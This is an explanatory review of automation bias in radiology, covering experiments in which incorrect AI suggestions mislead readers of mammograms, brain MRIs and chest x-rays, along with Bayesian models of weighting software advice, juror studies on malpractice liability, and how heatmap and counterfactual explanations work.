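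If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own (an invented figure), right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 45. This estimate also assumes that the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were as easy to rate as the other 28. If they were harder, the drop was smaller. But for the drop to be as small as 20 points, these radiologists would have had to rate only 40% of the 12 correctly when unaided, so a large effect seems likely.

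Less experienced readers were also swayed more when the suggested category was too high. The researchers' measure of bias averaged 4.0 for the inexperienced, 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a screening clinic, a rating that is too high can lead to more tests for a healthy woman.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether readers follow wrong advice only when they believe it comes from a machine. They showed eight chest x-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Everyone received wrong advice on two x-rays chosen at random.

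The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as much. Much of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to accept advice. Radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. Gaube and colleagues didn't measure unaided accuracy either, so these figures also combine the gain from right advice with the loss from wrong advice. But they assigned the wrong advice to x-rays at random, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

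They also report that 28% of the radiologists were "susceptible", meaning wrong both times they received wrong advice, and that 28% rejected it both times. These figures are close to what we would expect if all the radiologists were equally easy to mislead. If each had a 50% chance of going wrong on each x-ray, about 25% would be wrong twice and 25% right twice. With only two wrong suggestions per person, the experiment can't do much to identify radiologists who are unusually easy to mislead.

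### False flags on brain vessels

A fairer test has the same people read the same scans with and without the software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) did this with nine radiologists and 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. They used a commercial program that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. The program had put at least one false mark on ten of the scans, typically on a loop or another harmless shape in a vessel. When using the program, the radiologists looked at its marks before the original images. Their two readings were at least four weeks apart.

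Readers rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The three trainees gave the falsely marked places a rating of 1 in 19 of 30 readings without the program, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For the three board-certified radiologists, the count fell from 18 to 14, a change that could be due to chance. For the three neuroradiology specialists, it was 19 both times.

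The trainees mostly seem to have become unsure. Their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, which was not statistically significant, so many of them probably moved from "certainly not" to "likely not" without diagnosing an aneurysm. But they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false findings with the program, compared with 9 without it. Scoring only the diagnosis would have missed most of this harm.

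The trainees also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. The other two groups found nearly all of them even without it. Across all nine readers, sensitivity rose from 0.88 to 0.97, specificity stayed at 0.79, and the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds.

The specialists' result comes from three people and ten falsely marked scans, which is too little evidence to conclude that experience makes a reader immune to wrong advice. Kim and colleagues also chose scans for the marks that the program made, so they learned little about what happens when it misses an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that a commercial product had been tuned for high sensitivity, and worried little about misses.

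### Cancers that the software misses

Researchers worried about misses long before the current programs. Computer-aided detection, an older generation of software, put prompts on mammograms where it detected possible signs of cancer. AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers* reports that a standard analysis of one British dataset found no net effect of the prompts on detection. A second analysis of the same data found that they helped in some cases and did harm in others, depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case.

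Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) then tested the harm directly in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They built a set of 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and made sure the software had got half of the cancers wrong. Twenty readers saw its output and 19 others read the same cases without it. The readers with the software found fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for the cancers it had failed to prompt correctly.

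Prompting software may do the most harm to the best readers. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) separated readers by skill. According to Roy and colleagues, the software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancer from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. This makes sense for omission errors, since a missing prompt can only do harm if the reader would otherwise have found the cancer.

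*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger loss with a current program. Ten readers from England's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial program that marked any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. The program missed 14 of the 40 cancers and put false marks on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

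On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone, but only five or six with the program. To find the rest, readers only needed to keep looking in unmarked areas, without having to reject a wrong suggestion.

The false marks had the opposite effect from the one Kim and colleagues found. On those 14 mammograms, specificity rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the program, so readers cleared more healthy women even though the program had wrongly marked them. Experienced readers may be good at dismissing false marks, but that alone wouldn't make them more accurate than they were unaided. Low scores on the marks may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman's mammogram with marks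 scored at 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers would have recalled her for more tests when unaided, and two with the program. The researchers counted these marks as false positives because each reached the cut-off, but a reader could sensibly take a score of 10 out of 100 as a sign that cancer was unlikely.

Another possibility is that the readers, who all read unaided first, were more reluctant to recall women the second time. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity with or without a program. Their eye movements are some evidence against a general reluctance, which should also have changed how they read the mammograms that the program got right.

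### Where readers look

Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' gaze and counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the program and 0.47 without it. On the falsely marked mammograms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with the program and 0.56 without it. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers saw these changes only when the program was wrong, which fits deference to the program better than a general reluctance to recall patients.

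Hall also quotes them as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. The gaze data can't support that causal claim. Over a 25-second reading, the number of fixations fell only from about 12 to 11, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Readers may have looked at many of the missed cancers and decided they were probably harmless because they were unmarked. Fewer fixations may be as much a result of that decision as a cause of the misses.

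When software marks the right places, changing where readers look can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, twelve breast radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without a program that scored suspicious areas. With the program, they looked at areas containing cancer for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. Their average AUROC rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and they took no longer. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although that difference could be due to chance.

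In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases. A reassured radiologist will save time on a healthy woman but may miss a cancer that the program scored too low, and she can't distinguish the two cases by the score.

Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should set their programs to miss fewer cancers without adding marks. This is hard for a given program, because lowering the cut-off to catch more cancers also produces more marks. AuntMinnie reports that readers in the Taib study already took 34 seconds over mammograms with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds over those with none.

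In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing a program's output and gave reasons for any changes. When they changed a category, they were about as likely to say that the program had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was trust in the program. People aren't always right about their own reasons, but the distinction matters because a trainee who feels surer without seeing anything new has learned nothing more from the image.

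### When help turns to harm

Whether a program helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong as well as on how readers respond. Suppose that right advice adds g percentage points to readers' accuracy, wrong advice costs them l points, and a share w of the advice is wrong. The average change is

$$(1 - w)\,g - w\,l$$

Setting this to zero gives the break-even share of wrong advice:

$$w^{*} = \frac{g}{g + l}$$

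Below it the program helps readers on average, and above it the program makes them worse.

Taib and colleagues' result suggests an l of 32 for cancers that the program misses. A g of 5 is an assumption, chosen to be close to the rise in sensitivity that Gommers and colleagues measured. The break-even share is then 5/37, or 13.5%. Since both numbers concern sensitivity, w here is the share of *cancers* that the program misses, and mammograms of healthy women are not counted. A program that missed 10% of cancers would raise the readers' sensitivity by 1.3 points, and one that missed 20% would lower it by 2.4. The program missed 35% of cancers in Taib and colleagues' test set, which would mean a loss of about 8 points.

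The threshold moves a lot with the assumptions:

| Gain from right advice | Break-even if wrong advice costs 32 points | Break-even if it costs 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| 5 points | 13.5% | 25.0% |
| 10 points | 23.8% | 40.0% |

Experiments without unaided readings, such as the one by Dratsch and colleagues, give only the denominator of the fraction, g + l. For the inexperienced radiologists in that experiment, g + l is about 60, so the break-even share would be 8% if right suggestions added 5 points and 25% if they added 15.

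Gommers told RSNA that the risk from wrong information is relatively low, because several studies have found that AI reads mammograms as well as radiologists do. Going by the formula, equal skill probably isn't enough to guarantee a low risk. The radiologists in her study missed about 18% of the cancers when unaided, and a program that missed the same share would exceed the 13.5% threshold. Yet those radiologists did better with the program, even with its errors. So either it missed fewer cancers than they did, or its misses lowered their performance by fewer than 32 points. The second explanation is quite possible, given how Taib and colleagues chose their cases.

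In the pathology trial, the software was wrong in 2.3% of readings, far below any threshold in the table. The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, and all eight improved.

The formula counts every error equally, which works poorly when right advice prevents one kind of error and wrong advice causes another. Kim and colleagues put the share of people with a brain aneurysm at about 2%. At that rate, 20 of every 1,000 patients have one, and the trainees in their experiment would find about six more of these with the program than without it. Suppose the program also put a false mark on a fifth of the other 980 scans (an invented rate). If the trainees responded as they did in the experiment, they would order about 78 extra follow-up scans. Whether finding six more aneurysms justifies those scans and the worry they cause depends on how many of the six would have burst and what treatment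 would have involved.

### Labels made with a program's help

To calculate any of these numbers, researchers have to know which advice was wrong, which is harder when software has helped produce the answers they check it against. Labelling scans is slow and expensive, so some developers ask annotators to confirm or correct a program's predictions. If annotators tend to accept the program's mistakes, those mistakes enter the training data for the next program, and perhaps the reference standard that researchers use to test it.

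Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, studied a version of this with 51 Hungarian high-school students. The students sorted 50 knee x-rays by whether they showed osteoarthritis, once alone and once with a program that was right on 70% of them. The x-rays and the labels used to train the program both came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the collection used for the refried-beans result.

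Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the program. Baltay and colleagues then had a radiologist and two trainees regrade the x-rays, and they judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 ambiguous x-rays.

The panel also found osteoarthritis in five of the 25 knees that the collection labelled as healthy. A program trained on such labels can learn to miss the same disease. Students scored against those labels are then marked right for agreeing with the program's miss and wrong for spotting the disease, so over-reliance looks like good judgement. The panel's answers may not have been better, however. Its members agreed only modestly before discussing the cases, and they graded knees more severely in general.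 Whether the students seemed to rely too much on the program's positive or negative answers depended on how the researchers treated the ambiguous x-rays.

The students answered before they saw the program's answer, so the experiment doesn't show how strongly a pre-filled label biases the person checking it. That bias could well be stronger, because the annotator has no earlier answer to defend. To test this directly, researchers could pre-fill the labels on a random half of the scans, then compare the final labels in both halves with a reference standard that no program had influenced.

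### From the test room to the clinic

Except in the pathology trial, the experiments used far more wrong advice than readers should meet at work:

| Experiment | Readers | Wrong advice | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues | 39 | half of the 30 cancers | different readers |
| Gaube and colleagues | 265 | 2 of 8 cases | none |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 | 12 of 40 cases | none |
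| Kim and colleagues | 9 | 10 of 20 cases | same readers |
| Taib and colleagues | 10 | 28 of 60 cases | same readers |
| Guo and colleagues | 8 | 15 of 658 cases | same readers |

Researchers show readers deliberately wrong advice because a program's misses are rare in ordinary screening. If a program misses one cancer in ten and fewer than one screened woman in 100 has cancer, a reader would have to go through more than 1,000 mammograms, on average, to see one miss.

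In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that Dratsch and colleagues showed that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening, because the program was made up, its error rate was high and no patient faced any consequences. That seems fair, and it's hard to tell whether the laboratory results overstate or understate the effect. Readers who keep running into mistakes may grow wary, in which case l would be larger in a clinic where the program is nearly always right. Dratsch and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both began with correct examples to build trust, which brings their experiments closer to that situation but can't reproduce months of reliable service. If l does grow as errors become rarer, the break-even formula understates the risk of very accurate programs.

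However, researchers tend to choose difficult cases. Without the program's help, the readers in Taib and colleagues' study wrongly recalled 79% of the healthy women whose mammograms it had marked, a rate no screening service could sustain. People probably rely on advice more when they find a case difficult, so the same readers might resist a wrong suggestion on an easier mammogram.

The share of patients with the disease in a test set can change how people read the images. Two-thirds of the women in Taib and colleagues' set had cancer, and readers who come to expect cancer may search harder and recall more women than they would at work. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied this bias in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They used a set in which half the women had cancer, and kept radiologists' original decisions about the same mammograms in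 routine screening for comparison.

Readers in a test also know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. This might make them careless, or being observed might make them more careful than usual. They usually work alone, without the second reader who might catch a missed cancer in a screening programme. The second reader is less likely to catch it if both readers see the same software's marks, because a missing mark could mislead them both.

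## Why readers defer or disregard: weighing two opinions, and the legal risk

A reader who ignored the software completely would never follow it into an error, but she would also get nothing from it when it was right. To judge whether readers defer too much or too little, we need a rule for how far the software's output should move them. Bayes' rule supplies one:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{reader's odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio of the software's output}$$

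The reader estimates the odds of pneumonia from her own look at the scan and what she knows about the patient. The hypothetical pneumonia program flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it, so its flag has a likelihood ratio of 9.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the program then flags the x-ray. Her odds should rise to 9 to 4, a 69% chance.

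### Counting the same evidence twice

The 69% answer is right only if the reader and the program make their errors independently, which they often won't, because both use the same x-ray. For example, the reader's 20% may come from a faint patch that could be only overlapping ribs, and such patches may also trigger the program. Among patients whose x-rays look like this, the program might still flag 90% of those with pneumonia, but also 30% of those without it. The ratio is then 3, the odds rise to 3 to 4, and the right answer is 43%.

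Counting patients gives the same result. Of 100 patients whom the reader puts at 20%, 20 have pneumonia and 80 don't. If the program's errors are independent of the reader's, it flags 18 of the 20 and 8 of the 80, so 18 of its 26 flags are right. If overlapping ribs mislead both the reader and the program, it flags 18 of the 20 and 24 of the 80, so only 18 of its 42 flags are right.

A reader who answers 69% in the second case has counted the patch twice, once in her own 20% and again through the flag that the patch set off. The ratio she needs is the one for patients who look to her like this patient:

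$$\text{ratio} = \frac{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{disease, reader's impression})}{P(\text{flag} \mid \text{no disease, reader's impression})}$$

A manufacturer's sensitivity and specificity are averages over all patients, so she can't work this ratio out from them.

The same problem arises when the program doesn't flag an image. If its errors were independent of the reader's, the absence of a flag would have a likelihood ratio of 1/9 and would lower her estimate of pneumonia from 20% to 2.7%. But if the program misses 30% of the faint pneumonias that she also finds doubtful, and still clears 90% of healthy patients, the ratio is 1/3 and her estimate should fall only to 7.7%.

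Double counting is less of a worry when the reader's opinion is based on information the program never received. If her 20% estimate came from the patient's fever and cough, the program can't have been responding to those, and she can give the flag a weight closer to its full ratio of 9.

### What 227 radiologists did

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how closely radiologists follow this rule. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and drew the cases from 324 past patients at Stanford. The software was CheXpert, a research program trained on 224,316 chest x-rays. It gave a probability for each disease instead of a flag, and it had no information about the patient beyond the image.

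The radiologists read x-rays in four conditions: the x-ray alone, with the program's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. For each possible finding, the radiologist set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether she would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. The other 68 read the same x-rays with and without the program, so the researchers could measure how much each radiologist's answers changed.

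Five chest specialists set the reference standard by reading every x-ray alongside the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. The main results measure detection of two broad findings against this expert opinion: a pale patch in the lung, and an abnormality of the heart or the centre of the chest.

The program had an AUROC of 0.85, which beat 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining its score with the radiologists' unaided readings raised the AUROC to 0.88, so using both could improve on the program alone.

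The radiologists didn't get that gain. They did pay attention to the program, and seeing its probabilities shrank the gap between those and their own by 18%. But on average their answers came no closer to the specialists' verdict. Seeing the patient's history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. Having both made no detectable difference beyond their separate effects.

The program had little effect on average because its gains and losses roughly cancelled out. It made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. It also helped radiologists who were unsure without it, but made those who were already confident that a finding was absent less accurate.

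### Too little weight on an inflated ratio

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the combination rule with adjustable weights:

$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = b \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{reader's odds})$$

A reader who follows the rule exactly has b and d both equal to 1. If b is larger than d, she gives the program more weight than her own reading, which the team calls automation bias. They call the reverse automation neglect. They estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the typical radiologist gave the program's evidence far less weight than her own.

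The best-fitting version also assumed that radiologists treat the program's errors as independent of their own. So they started from a ratio that was often too large and then gave it too little weight. With the estimated weights, the reader at 20% who sees a flag with an apparent ratio of 9 would move to about 34%. This is only an illustration, because the weights were estimated from responses to probabilities, not flags. Her move is too small if the correct probability is 69% or 43%, but too large if the program errs on exactly the same patients as she does, because the flag then adds nothing and the correct probability is still 20%.

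Underweighting the program's opinion can't by itself explain why the program did harm. A reader who adjusts her judgment in the right direction, but too little, still ends up closer to the right answer than she began. Double counting can do harm because it can make her adjust too far or even in the wrong direction.

The wrong direction is the harder one to picture. Suppose 10% of patients have a lung opacity, a radiologist puts this patient at 50%, and the program says 30%. Compared with the average patient, 30% is high, and a reader who treats it as fresh evidence will multiply her odds by almost four and arrive at 79%. But the program has looked at the same patch that made her say 50% and was less impressed by it. If it has picked up everything in the image that she has, the answer should be nearer 30%. (These numbers are invented, but in the experiment the radiologists did raise their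 probabilities, on average, when the program gave one between 20% and 60%, where the rule called for lowering them.)

The team sorted the readings by what the assumption of independence would do to the radiologist's adjustment, then measured what seeing the program's output had actually done to her error:

| If the radiologist assumes independence, her adjustment is | Share of readings | Change in average error with the program |
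|---|---|---|
| in the right direction and not too large | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| in the right direction but possibly too large | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The error here is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, counted as 0% or 100%. The average of the three rows, weighted by their shares, is almost exactly zero.

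I̶t is worth separating two claims in this analysis.

The finding that the program made some readings worse is fairly secure, because it comes from comparing readings with and without the program. The explanation that double counting was the reason depends on a statistical reconstruction of what each radiologist should have concluded. The team hadn't registered this part of the analysis in advance, and their fitted model predicts an improvement of only 1.8 points in the first row, where they observed 9.5. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on belief updating, also found automation neglect, which adds some support for the claim that radiologists gave the program little weight.

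Radiologists underweight software, yet they followed it into many errors in the wrong-advice experiments. The tasks differed, though, in that several programs in those experiments marked a place or named a category, and a reader who never looks closely at an unmarked area isn't weighing two opinions. Both problems can also occur in the same reader. Someone who gives a program a quarter of the weight it deserves on average may still give it too much when it repeats her own mistake. Rajpurkar, one of the experimenters, described the situation in the RSNA press release as being "stuck between distrust and dependence".

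Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should decide whether an x-ray shows a lung opacity, given how radiologists behave in practice. Even when a missed finding is extremely harmful, the best policy sends only 51% of cases to a radiologist, mostly without the program's output. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist who can see that output. This supports the separate roles that Rajpurkar and Topol proposed, though not independently, since Rajpurkar worked on both. The calculation also considers only one finding at a time.

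### What the patient's history added

Of the experiment's arms, the history arm came closest to clinical judgement. Its result supports the idea that clinicians have useful information the software lacks, but the effect was small. The average error was about 22 percentage points, so a 4% reduction is less than one percentage point.

Some of that reduction may reflect agreement between people who had read the same history, because the specialists who set the reference standard saw it too. But the test might well have found a larger benefit if it had scored radiologists on the cause of a pale patch, because history helps more with identifying the cause than with seeing the patch. In the paper's example, a persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while blood from a cancer becomes more likely without a cough.

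### Experience is a poor guide

The program's effect varied between radiologists, and 48% of them did better with it on average. Yu and colleagues (2024) analyzed the same data and, as Agarwal and colleagues report, found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted how much a radiologist gained or lost. A hospital therefore couldn't count on reaching the radiologists who benefit by, for instance, giving the software only to junior staff.

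This doesn't fit easily with the mammography and aneurysm experiments, in which less experienced readers were easier to mislead. But those experiments measured the response to incorrect advice, and less experienced readers may also gain more from correct advice, as the trainees in the aneurysm experiment did. The two effects could cancel out in an overall average.

Self-knowledge may be a better predictor of who gains from AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found larger gains among radiologists whose beliefs about their own accuracy were better calibrated. This fits the combination rule, because a reader who overestimates her own accuracy starts from odds that are too extreme, so the program's output moves her too little.

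### How jurors judge a radiologist who overrules the software

A radiologist may also follow a flag she doesn't believe, because she fears a lawsuit if she dismisses it and turns out to be wrong. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues have studied how jurors would treat her.

In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in one of two invented cases. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, with terrible results for the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the two groups as 652 and 682 people, whom the researchers split at random among five versions of the story. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports these results for the brain bleed:

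| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI in the story | about 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | about 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and the jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. With about 130 jurors in each, the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is unlikely to be.

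Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, brought this work to wider attention in November 2026. He gives the exact figures as 72.9% for the bleed and 78.7% for the lung cancer. He also reports that fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they had data on the AI's error rate. Radiologists have to dismiss false flags all the time, but a juror who doesn't know how many flags are false when a disease is rare may see a dismissal as reckless.

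The group's next experiment, published in Nature Health in March 2026, varied what the radiologist did. According to the preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed on the brain scan, but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received a drug that worsens bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

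In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without the result and then again with it. Of the jurors who read the first version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) decided that he had failed in his duty of care, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) for the second. The second figure is close to the 56% for a radiologist with no AI in the earlier experiment. Reading the scan unaided first may therefore remove most of the added legal risk of disagreeing with the AI, although the comparison is loose because it spans two experiments.

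The jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice and still rejected the AI's correct flag, although the patient was no better off. A hospital that adopted double reading because of this result would gain legal protection, but it would need other evidence that its radiologists caught more bleeds. The experiment also included only a case in which the AI was right, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who read twice and then accepted an AI error.

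All of these jurors gave an opinion after reading a short summary, whereas real juries hear expert witnesses and deliberate. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* also notes that most radiology malpractice suits never reach trial. Expectations about juries can still influence settlements, and radiologists' beliefs about juries can influence how they read images.

### From legal risk to extra scans

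Legal risk can change what a radiologist does without changing what she believes. In the decision model that Agarwal and colleagues use, a radiologist recommends follow-up when

$$\text{odds of disease} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

The team estimated from the radiologists' choices that a typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, so she would recommend follow-up when the probability of disease is above one in three.

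Suppose a radiologist gives a patient a 10% chance of disease, then sees a flag with a likelihood ratio of 3. Her estimate rises to 25%, which isn't enough for follow-up. But if a miss would be twice as bad for her once the software has flagged the scan (an invented figure), her threshold falls to 20%, and she orders the extra scan. An observer might call this automation bias, although she weighed the evidence correctly. Better training in interpreting the software wouldn't change her decision, but a change in the law might.

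Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, in which clinicians order scans and examinations to protect themselves. The juror experiments show a motive for it, but they didn't measure what radiologists do. The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues used past patients, so nobody could be sued over a reading, and it can't show how strong the motive is in practice. Agarwal and colleagues did check whether radiologists only revised their probabilities upwards, as someone afraid to rule out a disease might, and found that they also revised downwards when the program gave a finding a very low probability.

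Legal risk gives radiologists more reason to accept an AI's flag than to overrule it. A patient may sue if the radiologist dismissed a real bleed, but a patient who avoided a pointless scan because the radiologist correctly overruled a false flag will probably never know about it.

### Who pays when the software is wrong

Always agreeing with the software wouldn't protect a radiologist from liability either. In *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*, Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues (2024) set out how an expert witness might assess such a case. They would hold the physician or hospital potentially responsible for passively accepting a wrong output, and also for failing to use AI when it was available and necessary. If the output was wrong because of poor training data or design, they would hold the developers potentially responsible, perhaps along with the institution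 that bought the product. Both could apply to the same wrong flag, so a court would have to decide whether the physician should have noticed the error.

A patient who sues also has to prove that the error caused the harm, which is the kind of causal judgement clinicians make. The juror experiments left this question out, because jurors were told that the missed bleed led to the brain damage. In a real case, lawyers could argue about whether the patient would have recovered if the radiologist had seen the bleed.

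There are few precedents. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Device law, like the licence, presents the physician as the one who decides.

On 9 November 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association adopted a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the association will also seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation. Such a law would give physicians less reason to order defensive scans. It could also protect a radiologist who carelessly rejected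 a correct flag, unless it covered only reasonable disagreement.

Jurors may be fairly tolerant of physicians who accept AI advice. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice. The researchers concluded that physicians who follow AI advice to give a non-standard treatment are probably safer from lawsuits than many people assume. If jurors are similarly tolerant, the legal pressure to agree with AI could extend beyond detection to claims about what will help the patient.

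### When a reader should follow a doubtful flag

Disregarding correct advice harms patients too. In the earlier example of 100 patients to whom the reader gives a 20% chance of pneumonia, the program that overlapping ribs can mislead flags 42, of whom 18 have pneumonia. If she dismisses every flag, she avoids 24 false alarms but misses those 18 patients. If a false alarm does half as much harm as a miss, dismissing all the flags does as much harm as 18 misses, and following them all does as much as 12. She should therefore follow them, even though most are wrong.

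An experiment that counts only how often readers follow wrong advice can't show whether a change in their behaviour is an improvement, because a warning that made readers reject all advice would score perfectly. Researchers also need to count how often readers reject correct advice.

Hospital records are open to the same confusion. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used software to look for clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or started checking it less carefully. Either would lower the rejection rate, so telling them apart requires an independent verdict on the scans where the radiologist and the software disagreed.

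## Explanations and other safeguards: whether they help readers catch errors

Explanations are extra output meant to show how a program reached its score. They could help a radiologist decide whether to reject a flag by showing her what set it off. The FDA has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Most experiments on explanations test detection, but one of the largest asked clinicians what was causing a patient's illness.

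### How software draws a heatmap

A heatmap is a coloured layer over a scan, brightest where the image did most to raise the program's score. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which produces heatmaps and was used in 20 of the studies.

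Grad-CAM works on a late stage of the network, where the image has become a stack of coarse grids, often only 7 squares by 7. Each grid F records where one learned feature appears in the image, such as a sharp edge or a tube. The method measures how much the score would rise if a feature became slightly stronger, and averages this over all the squares to get the feature's weight:

$$a_k = \text{average over squares of } \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial F_k(\text{square})}$$

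The heat in each square is the weighted sum of the features there, with negative totals set to zero:

$$\text{heat}(\text{square}) = \max\left(0, \sum_k a_k F_k(\text{square})\right)$$

The software then stretches this grid over the whole x-ray, so the result looks like a soft cloud.

Suppose a program for detecting collapsed lungs gives a weight of 0.2 to a feature that responds to the lung's edge and 0.5 to one that responds to tubes (invented numbers). A square of the image where the edge feature has a value of 3 gets a heat of 0.6, and a square over a chest drain where the tube feature has a value of 4 gets 2.0. The drain is therefore brightest on the heat map. A radiologist who notices this may realise that the program is detecting the treatment.

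The heatmap calculation uses only the image and the score. Heat over the patch in the coughing woman's lung means the patch raised her pneumonia score, and the heat would look the same if the patch were blood. A heatmap also shows where the program responded but not what it responded to. The faint noise from an emergency room's x-ray machine covers the whole image, including the lungs, so a program that relies on that noise could still produce reassuring heat over the lungs.

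### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is an edited version of the scan that would have changed the program's output. The software looks for the smallest edit that does this:

$$\text{minimise } \text{distance}(x, x') \quad \text{so that} \quad \text{score}(x') < \text{cut-off}$$

Here x is the original scan and x′ is the edited one. Developers often use an image generator to keep x′ looking like a real scan. If erasing the drain lowers the score for a collapsed lung below the cut-off, the drain influenced the program's result. Unlike a heatmap, the edited scan shows the reader what changed as well as where.

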